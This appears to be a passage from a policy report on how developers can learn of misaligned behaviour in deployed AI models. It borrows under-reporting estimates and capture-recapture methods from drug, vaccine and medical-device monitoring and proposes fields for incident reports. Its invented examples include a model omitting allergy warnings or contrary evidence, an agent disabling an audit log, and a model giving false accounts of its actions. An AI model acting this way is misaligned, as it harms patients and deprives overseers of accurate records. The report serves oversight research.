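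A year without reports can be weak evidence that a model is behaving well, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model leaves out important contrary evidence 500 times in a year. Analysts notice one omission in ten and complain about half of those, which makes 25 complaints. Contractors try to pass on one complaint in five, and security officers release one in ten of these. The developer should expect half a report a year and, if the reports are independent, has about a 61% chance of receiving none. If it began the year thinking there was a 50% chance that the model was free of this fault, twelve months without a report should raise that estimate only to about 62%.

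These numbers are invented, and better ones would change the result. If security officers released every report that contractors tried to pass on, the developer would expect five a year, and the chance of receiving none in a year would fall below 1%. A developer therefore needs to know how the channel works before it can be reassured by a lack of reports. It could learn something by asking each command how many complaints it had received and how many it had forwarded, since a command may be able to release those totals even when it cannot release the complaints.

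### Cleared developer staff as a channel

A developer can avoid some of these losses by placing its own security-cleared staff on the government's side. OpenAI has promised to do this for its classified cloud deployments, and says its safety and alignment researchers will help improve the systems over time. A cleared researcher with a need to know could read the forty reports, the prompt and the summary, then write the invented test case about the shipping company. The uncleared training team would still depend on a sanitised version, but its writer would understand the model and know which details the team needed.

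The main objection is that staff on the inside give a vendor influence over military operations. Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power over" it. Under Secretary Michael complained that Anthropic had asked for an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that he was referring to Anthropic's offer to let the department call it in real time for exceptions to its usage limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond those limits.

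The fear is reasonable even if the accusation was weak, because an officer in the middle of an operation should not have to wonder whether a company's employee will object. But the company's staff can read logs without controlling the model, and the Pentagon could write that limit into the contract. It could give cleared staff access only to completed work, deny them any power to change the running system, and have a government official decide which cases they see. They would still influence the next version of the model, which the Pentagon could test before accepting.

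Conflicts of interest are harder to solve. A developer's employee may prefer to blame the analyst's prompt or the contractor's search software rather than the model. The government should therefore keep its own copy of the evidence and ask somebody independent to review disputed cases. OpenAI says the department plans a working group of AI developers, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff. The group could agree on a common procedure for such cases, so that reports would be handled the same way whichever vendor had won the contract.

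With those limits, cleared staff are probably the best available channel for a classified cloud service, because they can examine an event that nobody could describe adequately in an unclassified email. They can do much less for a copy of the model on a disconnected ship, because they would have to go aboard or wait for the crew to bring the logs ashore.

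## How many events go unreported

A developer that receives ten reports about a model cannot tell from them whether there were twelve events or ten thousand. To estimate the total, it needs the reporting fraction, which is the share of events that end up as reports in the database. The under-reporting rate is one minus this share. To calculate the reporting fraction, researchers need a second count of the same events that does not depend on anyone choosing to file a report. They have made many such counts for drugs, vaccines and medical devices, and the reporting fractions range from more than two-thirds to less than one in 10,000.

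### Comparing reports with a fuller count

Researchers can get a fuller count through intensive monitoring, which means following a group of patients and asking each of them about side effects. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) did this for eye drops that their own company sells, in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*. They contacted 246 glaucoma patients in Peru three times over 60 days and recorded 94 adverse reactions, or 64 for every 10,000 daily doses. In 13 other countries, the company sold 195 million daily doses over five and a half years and received 75 spontaneous reports, or 0.0038 for every 10,000 doses. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a reporting fraction of 0.006%, or about one reaction in 17,000.

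That fraction is probably too low, because patients do not use every bottle a company sells, and people mention more symptoms when asked. But the two groups also reported different kinds of reactions. All 94 reactions in the monitored group were mild, and 76 were eye irritation, which the product information already listed. About a quarter of the spontaneous reports described moderate or severe reactions, and a quarter described unlisted ones. People were more likely to report a reaction if it was serious or unexpected, and most other reactions went unreported.

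Researchers can also count cases in hospital records. Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions*, studied toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction, usually to a drug, in which large areas of skin detach. Canada's reporting programme received 25 reports of it between 1995 and 2000. In that period, 14 burn centres admitted 250 patients with the condition, which gives a reporting fraction of 10%. National discharge records contained 4,349 admissions under a broader diagnostic code. The researchers estimated that 15.5% of these, or 674, were toxic epidermal necrolysis, which gives a reporting fraction of 4%.

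The 10% figure is probably too high, because the burn centres' count leaves out patients treated elsewhere. The 4% figure depends on the estimate of 15.5%. If the true share had been 10%, there would have been about 435 cases and a reporting fraction of nearly 6%. On any of these figures, doctors failed to report at least nine in ten cases, even though the reaction is hard to miss.

A hospital could measure its reporting of AI errors in the same way. It could check every AI-drafted note from one week against patients' charts, count the wrong or missing allergies, and see how many appear in its incident system.

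### Estimating the total from two overlapping lists

Even a careful check misses some events. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count wild animals, estimates how many events are missing from two incomplete lists based on how much the lists overlap.

Suppose pharmacists report 40 AI-drafted notes with a wrong allergy, and a separate audit finds 30, of which 12 are also on the pharmacists' list. The pharmacists therefore caught 12 of the audit's 30 notes, or 40%. If they caught the same share of all such notes, their 40 reports are 40% of a total of 100. The two lists together contain 58 different notes, so an estimated 42 are on neither. In general, if the lists contain *L*<sub>1</sub> and *L*<sub>2</sub> events and share *a* of them, the estimated total is

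*N* = *L*<sub>1</sub> × *L*<sub>2</sub> / *a*

The hospital could do this calculation without sending the developer any patient's details. The developer would need only the three counts and the number of notes the model had written.

Carmona, Vilaró and colleagues (2018), in *Hepatitis A surveillance*, applied the method to two lists of infections in Catalonia from 2011 to 2015. Doctors had reported 547 cases and laboratories 216, with 105 on both lists. The researchers used Chapman's formula, which corrects a bias in small samples by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result:

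*N* = (548 × 217) / 106 − 1 ≈ 1,121

Doctors had therefore reported about 49% of cases and laboratories 19%.

The method assumes that no cases enter or leave the population during the study, that researchers can tell when the same case is on both lists, and that every case has the same chance of getting onto a given list. The lists must also be independent, meaning that a case on one is no more or less likely to be on the other. If a doctor who files a report also tends to alert the second system, the lists will overlap too much and the estimated total will be too low. In the allergy example, suppose the auditors had chosen charts partly because pharmacists had complained about them, and 24 of their 30 notes were already on the pharmacists' list. The formula would give a total of 50 instead of 100.

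Independence is hard to verify with only two lists. Carmona and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 0.99 between their lists, where 1 means independence, and took it as confirmation. But they calculated the ratio using an estimate of missing cases that already assumes independence, so it would have been close to 1 whether or not the lists were independent. Their data also show that some cases were more likely than others to be on a list. Doctors reported an estimated 77% of cases in children under 15 but 26% of those in older patients. Applying the formula to each age group separately gives a total of about 1,350, a fifth more than the combined estimate. A statistical model that allowed for age and other characteristics gave 1,120, with a wide margin of error (876 to 1,525).

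Researchers can reduce the problem by using more lists or by merging lists that depend on each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* combined two closely linked official registers into one list before comparing it with church death records.

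Applying capture-recapture to the public databases of AI incidents would be a mistake. Mengesha and colleagues describe the two main ones, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, as collections of news reports. A story that many newspapers cover is likely to enter both, so the overlap would make the databases look far more complete than they are. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that such databases miss incidents the media do not cover and overrepresent those involving large companies in English-speaking countries. An event inside a closed network has almost no chance of entering either database, and capture-recapture cannot estimate how many events neither could have included.

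The same limit applies inside a hospital. If neither the pharmacists nor the auditors can recognise a subtle omission, it is missing from both lists and from the estimated total. A hospital should also match the lists before it removes identifying details from the reports, because what remains may not be enough to show that two reports describe the same event.

### Estimates for drugs, vaccines and devices

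*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) provides the most widely cited estimate. It reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared spontaneous reports with the reactions researchers found through intensive data collection. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, which means about one reaction in 17 was reported. In the middle half of the studies, the rate ranged from 82% to 98%. Ten reports would represent about 56 reactions at the lower rate and 500 at the higher one.

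Serious drug reactions were not consistently better reported. In general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, it was 95% even for the more serious reactions. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, it was 85%. These rates leave out any reactions that the researchers' own monitoring missed.

For vaccines, researchers can compare how completely one reporting system captures different adverse events. Rosenthal and Chen (1995), in *The reporting sensitivities of two passive surveillance systems for vaccine adverse events*, divided the rate at which doctors and others reported an event by its rate in controlled studies. One of the two systems was VAERS, the US system for reporting problems after vaccination. Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020), in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse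 Event Reporting System*, made similar comparisons using electronic health records from several large healthcare organisations. Verstraeten and colleagues (2001), in *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance*, used capture-recapture to study intussusception, in which part of a baby's bowel folds into itself. They linked VAERS to data from two other studies, matching cases by birth date, sex, state, and dates of vaccination and diagnosis.

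| Event | Share that reached VAERS | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) after the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine | 76% | Miller and colleagues |
| Polio caused by the oral polio vaccine | 68% | Rosenthal and Chen |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome (a nerve disorder) after an HPV vaccine | 64% | Miller and colleagues |
| Intussusception after rotavirus vaccine | 47% | Verstraeten and colleagues |
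| Guillain-Barré syndrome after the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine | 15–55% | Miller and colleagues |
| Anaphylaxis after six other vaccines | 13–27% | Miller and colleagues |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome after the 2012–13 seasonal flu vaccine | 12% | Miller and colleagues |
| Rash after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine | Under 1% | Rosenthal and Chen |

The share of polio cases reported is at least 68 times the share of rashes reported, although the same kinds of people could report both to the same system. Polio is serious, and a doctor who sees it soon after a polio vaccination will suspect the vaccine, whereas a rash is minor and has many possible causes.

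Some of these percentages are based on very few cases. The health records contained one case of Guillain-Barré syndrome in 2.8 million doses of the HPV vaccine. If they had contained two, the reporting fraction would have been 32% instead of 64%.

The share of events reported also depends on the people and institutions involved. After the 2009 pandemic vaccine, VAERS captured about 55% of the expected Guillain-Barré cases among men aged 17 to 44 in the US military, but only 15% among civilian men of the same ages. Miller and colleagues suggest that military policy on reporting may explain the difference, though the comparison rests on five military reports and eight civilian ones. They also suggest that official efforts to promote reporting during the pandemic may have raised the share of anaphylaxis cases reported. The National Academies' *Vaccine Safety Forum* (1997) cites an FDA study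 in which reporting rates varied substantially between states.

Medical devices provide the closest precedent for software in a hospital. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) surveyed a nationally representative sample of US hospitals about problems with ten kinds of device in 1984, before manufacturers had a legal duty to report. Hospitals reported 51% of the problems to an outside organisation, usually the manufacturer or a distributor, and 83% of those reports were oral. When a patient was injured, they reported the problem externally less than half the time. FDA never received reports of 99% of the problems.

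The audit also found that hospitals were more likely to contact someone outside the hospital when a device had a warranty or service contract, and when they blamed the manufacturer rather than the user. Both findings suggest that hospitals may be less likely to report problems with open-weight models. A downloaded model usually comes with no service contract, and a hospital that expects doctors to check every draft may treat a wrong allergy in a draft as the doctor's mistake.

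Hospitals' internal systems have improved since then. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, published in 2012 by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), estimated that these systems captured about 14% of the harm experienced by patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in 2025, traced events from October 2018 and found that hospitals had captured about half in their incident reports or other surveillance. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*.

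### Why no medical rate fits AI

The right multiplier for estimating events from reports was about 1.5 for polio after vaccination and in the thousands for irritation from eye drops, so a developer that multiplied its reports by 17, based on the median of 94%, could be far off. An AI agent that deletes a shared folder is more like the polio case, because the damage is obvious and can be traced to the agent through the logs. A missing allergy warning is more like eye irritation, because it looks minor, models are known to make such mistakes, and the doctor can fix it in seconds.

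The medical studies also had a clear definition of what to count. A neurologist can confirm Guillain-Barré syndrome from a patient's records, but auditors have no equivalent test for a misaligned omission. Two auditors may disagree about whether a summary should have mentioned a fact, and so calculate different reporting fractions from the same notes.

Reporting fractions also change over time. In *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026) found that drug reaction reports rose from 5.6 per 10,000 patients with prescriptions in 2017 to 12.3 in 2018, mostly because of non-serious reports from consumers. The rise probably reflects a rule change rather than more dangerous drugs. From November 2017, companies had to forward non-serious reports to the European database, and the rate for serious reactions stayed about the same.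 The researchers suspect that most older studies of under-reporting are now out of date, which presumably includes many of those in Hazell and Shakir's review.

Counts of AI incidents have the same weakness. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes how often people report events, how much they use the systems, and how often each use causes harm. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, which represented two cases, and 12 for 2025, which represented about 10,000 to 110,000 cases. Some of the 2025 entries described individual people, but others summarised many conversations, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A company's decision to publish a figure can therefore change the count far more than any change in its model.

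### Why people do not report

Researchers often classify the reasons for not reporting using the "seven deadly sins", a list Inman proposed in 1976. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes a review of studies of health professionals that used an expanded version. Ignorance of what to report was associated with under-reporting in 95% of the studies, lethargy (which includes lack of time) in 77%, and diffidence about reporting a mere suspicion in 72%. Fear of litigation or investigation appeared in only 24%, so legal protection for people who report would probably help less than a clear rule about what to report and an easy way to report it.

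Aung and colleagues also cite a survey in which physicians explained why they had not reported a reaction. About 76% said the reaction was already well known, 71% that it was too trivial, and 66% that they were unsure the drug had caused it. All three reasons apply to an AI-drafted note that omits a warning. For example, a doctor who has read that language models make mistakes may see no point in reporting another one.

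Patients give similar reasons for not reporting side effects. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies. Ignorance was a reason in ten, and lethargy and complacency (such as the belief that only safe drugs reach the market) in six each. Some patients were reluctant to report because nobody had responded to their earlier reports. Patients are a useful extra source of reports about drugs because they can feel side effects, but they seldom know that a model wrote part of their medical record.

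### What training, easier forms and mandates achieve

The best evidence for increasing reports of adverse drug reactions is for training healthcare professionals. Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals*, reviewed trials and other controlled studies for Cochrane, an organisation that evaluates medical evidence. They found that a teaching session combined with a reminder card and a report form may roughly triple the number of reports. In one study, adding questions about drug reactions to a hospital discharge form about doubled the number (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.83 times). The reviewers had low certainty in both results and could not draw firm conclusions about several other measures, such as putting a link to the report form in electronic patient records.

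If 6% of events are reported, tripling that share would still leave 82% unreported. AAFP's *Educational Interventions Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting* adds that all the studies took place in hospitals, mostly outside the United States, and that a common barrier was confusion about who was responsible for reporting. This confusion could be worse with AI, because the doctor, the pharmacist and the IT department can each assume that one of the others will report the event.

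Electronic forms have become common, but *Effectiveness of interventions to improve adverse drug reaction reporting by healthcare professionals* (2019) rated most studies of ways to improve reporting as low quality. There is even less evidence about feedback, but patients' complaints about unanswered reports suggest that replying would help, and it takes few resources.

Legal duties to report have had mixed results. Catalan doctors reported only about half of the estimated hepatitis A cases, although the law required them to report the disease. The United States began requiring medical device manufacturers to report in December 1984. According to GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989), only about a quarter of the manufacturers that FDA expected to report did so in any given year. A 1990 law strengthened the rules and extended them to hospitals. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) found that manufacturers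 filed almost four times as many reports in fiscal years 1991 to 1994 as in the four years before. But FDA did not systematically make sure anyone dealt with the problems promptly, so the system did not provide the early warning Congress had intended.

Hospitals sometimes fail to report events they know about, even when they are required to. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* examined 94 harmful events that hospitals had recorded internally. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of them to an outside body, and they reported five of those 15.

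The German increase shows that a reporting duty can work well when companies already have the reports and only need to pass them on, as was the case with the non-serious reports. A duty on deployers to inform a model's developer could similarly increase reporting of complaints that deployers have already received, but not of events that staff overlook or blame on something else.

### An illustrative calculation

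The numbers in this example are invented. Staff at 200 sites use a model ten million times a month, and one use in 100,000 leads to a misaligned act. A smaller network has five sites, with the same number of uses per site.

| Step | Share that gets through | 200 sites, per month | Five sites, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of the model | | 10,000,000 | 250,000 |
| Misaligned acts | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 2.5 |
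| Staff notice that something is wrong | 20% | 20 | 0.5 |
| They attribute it to the model | 50% | 10 | 0.25 |
| They file a report | 20% | 2 | 0.05 |
| The site forwards the report to the developer | 30% | 0.6 | 0.015 |

The reporting fraction is 0.6%. If the developer starts an investigation after three similar reports, the third report from the larger network will take five months to arrive on average, though the wait will vary by chance, usually between about two and nine months. The third report from the five-site network will take 200 months on average, or nearly 17 years, and by then the sites will probably have replaced the model several times.

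In each network, about 500 misaligned acts occur before the third report arrives, but the smaller network takes 40 times as long to reach that number. A developer with few closed deployments therefore cannot rely on spontaneous reports to detect rare events, even if staff at those sites are as conscientious as staff elsewhere.

Because the shares multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the number of reports. Labelling AI-written text might raise attribution from 50% to nearly 100%. If training tripled the share of events that staff report, as it may have done in the drug studies, the average wait for three reports from the 200-site network would fall from five months to less than two. Forwarding 90% of reports instead of 30% would have the same effect. With all three changes, the developer would receive about 11 reports a month from the 200-site network, but the five-site network would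 still need about 11 months to produce three.

An average forwarding share can hide sites that never report. A share of 30% across 200 sites could mean that every site forwards three reports in ten, or that 60 sites forward everything and 140 forward nothing. If misaligned acts were spread evenly across the sites, the developer would receive the same number of reports in either case. But if the acts occurred only on classified networks, and those were among the 140 sites that forward nothing, the developer would never learn of them.

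### What zero reports can rule out

At the event rate in the example, the developer has about a 55% chance of receiving no reports from the 200 sites in a month, so hearing nothing is as weak a sign of good behaviour here as it was for the intelligence summaries.

To find out what the silence does rule out, the developer can ask how high the event rate could be before a month without reports became unlikely. If reports arrive independently and the developer expects *m* of them, the chance of receiving none is *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *m* is about three, which is why statisticians call the result the rule of three. The expected number of reports is the number of uses times the event rate times the reporting fraction, so the upper limit on the event rate, with 95% confidence, is

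3 / (uses × reporting fraction) = 3 / (10,000,000 × 0.006) = 1 in 20,000

A month without reports is therefore compatible with up to 500 misaligned acts, five times as many as occurred in the example. If the developer assumed that every act would be reported, it would calculate a limit of about one in 3.3 million and be far too confident.

For the five-site network, the limit after a month without reports is one in 500 uses. After a year without reports, it would fall to one in 6,000 for that network and one in 240,000 across the 200 sites, provided the model, its use and the reporting fraction stayed the same.

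All these limits depend on the fraction of events that get reported, which the developer usually has to guess. If the true fraction were 0.06% rather than 0.6%, a month without reports from the 200 sites would rule out only rates above one in 2,000. A developer can test part of the reporting channel by asking each site to file a clearly marked practice report and counting how many arrive. The deployer has to check a sample of the model's work to estimate how many real events staff notice and report.

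## What a report must say about the model and the event

Analysts can pool reports only when the people who file them name both the product and the event in the same way. Suppose five hospitals each report one discharge summary with a missing allergy warning. All five use WardNote, a fictional note-writing tool built on a fictional open-weight model called Larch, but they call it "WardNote", "WardNote 3.2", "Larch", "the AI scribe" and "hospital software". A developer that investigates after three similar reports should now investigate. However, a search for "Larch" finds only one report, and a search for "WardNote" finds two. The reports are just as hard to combine if one hospital calls the event an omission, another a software fault and another a doctor's mistake.

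US federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" under a recent executive order, according to a banner on FDA's *Medline Removes or Corrects All Medline Brand Beds and Accessories* (2026), an unrelated recall notice. A search for the old term will miss some newer records.

### Identifying the model

The most reliable way to identify a set of weights is a fingerprint, or cryptographic hash. A standard algorithm such as SHA-256 turns the whole file into a string of 64 characters. Exact copies have the same fingerprint, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the fingerprint, so a hospital can safely email it.

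The report should name the published model that the file came from as well as give the file's fingerprint, because a fingerprint cannot show how similar two different files are. Hospitals often compress a model, storing each weight less precisely, so that it fits on a cheaper graphics processor. The compressed file has a new fingerprint but probably keeps most of the original's tendencies.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, also changes the weights or adds a separate file called an adapter, which needs its own fingerprint. If warnings go missing only at sites with one supplier's adapter, the supplier probably introduced the fault, but if they go missing at sites with several adapters, the original training is a more likely cause.

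Other parts of the system can cause the same omission without any fault in the weights. The system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request, may limit summaries to 150 words. Many systems also search a database and add the documents they retrieve to the prompt. If the search missed the page that recorded the allergy, the prompt would not have included it. A report about an agent should list the tools it could use and what it had permission to change. The version of the surrounding software also matters, as do settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is.

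A nurse cannot be expected to know any of this. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping a timestamped record of every model update, round of fine-tuning, and change to safeguards or tool access. The nurse then needs to report only the time of the event, and the IT department can look up the rest.

### Unique device identifiers

Most medical devices sold in the United States carry a unique device identifier. One part identifies the manufacturer and model, and a second part can include the lot, serial number or expiry date. If several pumps from one lot fail, the manufacturer can find the rest of that lot. For medical software that users download, the second part must include the version number.

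FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists fields for each device's identifier, model number, catalogue number and lot number, but none specifically for a software version. The FDA also removes some details, such as serial numbers, from the public copy of the identifier.

The larger problem is that the identifier belongs to the finished product. If two companies build tools on Larch, the tools have unrelated identifiers, so analysts could miss a fault that both tools inherit from the model. A tool that is not a medical device needs no identifier. Adding the fingerprint of the weights to each report would let analysts group the tools by model.

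The FDA is moving MAUDE's data into a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which also covers drugs, vaccines and food. But Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the launch did not change the requirements for submitting device reports, so the move alone does not add the missing information.

### Coding the event

Drug regulators solved much of the naming problem with a dictionary called MedDRA. It contains more than 80,000 phrases for describing medical events and links each to a standard term. "Feeling queasy", for example, becomes "nausea", which belongs to a wider group of digestive disorders. An analyst can then count cases of nausea however patients described it.

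The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) publishes a similar system for medical devices, a hierarchy of codes with 27 broad categories of device problem, including output, software and usage. FDA's *MDR Data Files* lists about 900 codes for device problems and more than 1,100 for patient problems.

Trained people can apply the broad categories fairly consistently. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), two researchers independently coded manufacturers' safety notices, and their agreement was 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But a pharmacist who has just found a missing warning knows much less about what went wrong than a manufacturer does when it finishes a safety notice.

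The codes also fit some events poorly. Between late April and late August 2026, the code "Appropriate Device Problem Term/Code Not Available" appeared 15,295 times in device reports and "Computer Software Problem" appeared 11,850 times, according to openFDA, the agency's public data service. A reporter might file a missing allergy warning under "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings", which had 156,996 entries and would fit a faulty glucose meter equally well.

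There are several competing taxonomies for AI incidents and no common set of terms. Sidhu and colleagues describe one that classifies a system's goals, methods and technical failures, and another that classifies harm. A third, from MIT, covers whether a person or an AI caused the event, whether the cause was intentional, and when it arose. The AI Incident Database hosts all of these but has not applied any of them to every entry. Using several is reasonable because they classify different things, but a developer cannot count similar events if each report uses a different taxonomy.

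MIT's taxonomy comes closest to having a category for misaligned behaviour, because a coder can mark an event as both intentional and caused by an AI. But to do so, the coder would have to decide what goal the model was pursuing, which is usually what the investigation needs to find out.

### Why "malfunction" fits misaligned behaviour badly

An agent that switches off the audit log to save time may still meet its specification, and so not count as malfunctioning, if it installs every security patch on time. If a model leaves out allergy warnings because training rewarded quick signatures, its software is also running correctly, and the fault is in what it learned to pursue.

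Some failures also can't be seen in any single case. Babic and colleagues describe a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. The estimate isn't necessarily a mistake, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the device gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are clearly wrong, but no individual report would show it. Misaligned omissions can likewise be seen only as a pattern across many summaries.

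A better list of codes would describe conduct that a witness or a log can establish. It could include:

- leaving out important information that was in the prompt;
- stating something false;
- breaking an explicit instruction;
- acting without permission;
- disabling or altering a record; and
- giving a false account of its own actions.

The suspected cause would go in a separate field, where "unknown" is an acceptable answer and the developer can later enter error, misuse or misaligned behaviour. Sidhu and colleagues already make this separation in their reporting template, which they designed so that reporters describe what the system visibly did and leave causal explanations for later.

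Any fixed list of categories will become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Reports therefore also need a description in ordinary words, so that analysts can reclassify incidents when the categories change.

### What MAUDE contains about AI devices

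Babic and colleagues examined reports about AI devices in a database built for hardware. They linked 943 reports to 823 AI devices. A laboratory system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 of the reports and a blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63% of the total. They report that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their table does not support the 98% figure, because the four most common product codes (FDA's labels for types of device) cover only 776 reports, or 82%. On either figure, the database contains almost nothing about most AI devices.

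Many reports also lacked basic facts:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, since the counts printed beside it (610 of 943 reports) come to 65%. The locations are missing partly because of the form. FDA's data files place the location in a section for hospitals and importers, so manufacturers' reports will often leave it blank. Without the location, an analyst still cannot tell whether a device fails more often in emergency rooms than in clinics.

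Manufacturers cannot always fill the gaps. The maker of the glucose monitor, for example, wrote that a user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff. The problem also occurs outside AI. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) reports on a study that found the FDA had let some companies submit "incomplete, inaccurate, and delayed" information, which led to an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events.

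The categories did little to separate the AI reports. Manufacturers filed 857 of them (91%) as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths, while malfunctions made up 77% of reports about other devices. Some of the reported malfunctions were users' mistakes, such as putting an expired test cartridge in a glucose monitor, as one man had done.

Both deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, and neither report attributed the death to it. In one, a woman called to say that her husband had died, and the company later clarified that the death was unrelated. In the other, the user had many health complications, and nothing suggested that the monitor was involved. Under FDA's rule, a report should be classified as a death only if the reporter believes the device caused or contributed to the death, or may have.

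Babic and colleagues also object to an injury report about HeartFlow, a service that analyses heart scans. The service gave a patient a false negative result, which the company traced to a human analyst rather than the software. This objection is weaker, because the rules cover events that involve user error, and the patient did need urgent treatment. It was correct to record an injury, but the database needed another field for the cause.

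### AI device recalls

Ren and colleagues examined 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, 43 of which had been recalled. Recalls affected 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study, 2.6% of those with one, and 7.2% of those whose documents did not say whether there had been a study. After the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, this missing information was associated with a 39% higher rate of recall, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high.

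Only 14 of the study's 43 recalled devices had a matching report in MAUDE. Another seven appeared only in safety notices manufacturers issued in Europe, and 22 appeared in neither source. The researchers searched by manufacturer and device name, so they may have missed reports that used a different name. But if MAUDE contained no warning about most of these devices, most of the recalls must have started with information from elsewhere.

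Vague reports may be a warning sign. Among the 18 devices with a problem coded as "insufficient information", nine had a recall, compared with 34 of the other 885. The numbers are small, and the analysis appears to include reports that arrived after a recall, so this does not prove that vague reports predict recalls.

### A minimum report

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that broad or ambiguous reporting requirements can discourage people from taking part or flood a system with inconsistent data. A short form with precise questions is therefore better than a long one that staff leave half empty.

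*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out an OECD framework of 29 reporting criteria, seven of them mandatory, selected from 88 in four existing systems. Supporting material is mandatory, while the name and version of the AI system are optional. This makes sense for a public database that accepts reports from people who may not know which model was involved. Reports from closed sites should instead require the name and version and make supporting material optional, because these sites usually know the version but may be unable to release the material.

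The template by Sidhu and colleagues requires the model's name and version. It has no specific fields for a fingerprint, fine-tuning, the system prompt or retrieved documents, although a reporter could mention them in a description of the deployment.

The table lists the fields from the two forms and adds the ones they lack. In the invented case, WardNote leaves a penicillin allergy out of a discharge summary, and a pharmacist notices before anyone is harmed. The last two columns show what a US hospital could send the developer without the patient's consent, and what a classified site could send about a similar omission.

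| Field | Sidhu template / OECD framework | Entry | Hospital | Classified site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event number | Assigned to each series / absent | Random number, 7K241F | Yes | Yes |
| Model and version | Required / optional | Larch 1.1 | Yes | Only if its use there is not secret |
| Fingerprint of weights | Absent / absent | 9f3c…e21a | Yes | Only if its use there is not secret |
| Fine-tuning | Absent / absent | Supplier's adapter, trained on discharge summaries | Description, not patient data | Perhaps a general description |
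| System prompt | Absent / absent | "Summarise in 300 words. Include allergies." | Yes, if the supplier agrees | Usually a paraphrase at most |
| Tools and permissions | Optional / autonomy level only | Could read charts but not change them | Yes | Often not |
| Retrieved documents | Absent / absent | Medicines list that recorded the allergy | Type, not text | Number and length at most |
| Software and settings | Partly covered / optional | WardNote 3.2, temperature 0.2 | Yes | Perhaps |
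| Date | Required / optional | 12 October 2026 | Usually only the year | Perhaps the quarter |
| What the model did | Optional / required | Left out an allergy that was in the prompt | Yes | In sanitised form |
| Prompt and output | Absent / supporting material required | Full text kept at the hospital | Not without removing identifying details | No; perhaps an invented substitute |
| Harm | Required / required | None; near miss | Yes | Perhaps |
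| Suspected cause | Required / required | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Similar events | Absent / absent | 9 of 60 summaries that needed an allergy warning | Yes | Perhaps |
| Exposure | Absent / breadth of deployment only | 2,100 summaries in October | Yes | Perhaps a range |

Near misses fit the OECD framework better than the template by Sidhu and colleagues, because the OECD framework lets a reporter choose "hazard" as the severity. The template requires reporters to select at least one type of harm and has no "none" option, so the pharmacist would have to tick "other" and explain.

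A hospital can release most of what the developer needs to combine its report with others, but a classified site may have to withhold even the model's name, because the name could reveal which model a particular command uses. A central defence office could reduce this problem by collecting reports from many commands and passing them on without saying where they came from.

When a site withholds information, it should mark the entry "withheld" on the form instead of leaving it blank. In MAUDE, FDA similarly replaces trade secrets with the code "(b)(4)" and private personal details with "(b)(6)". A developer that sees "withheld" can ask whether a cleared employee may read the entry, but a blank could also mean that nobody knew the answer.

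### Duplicate reports

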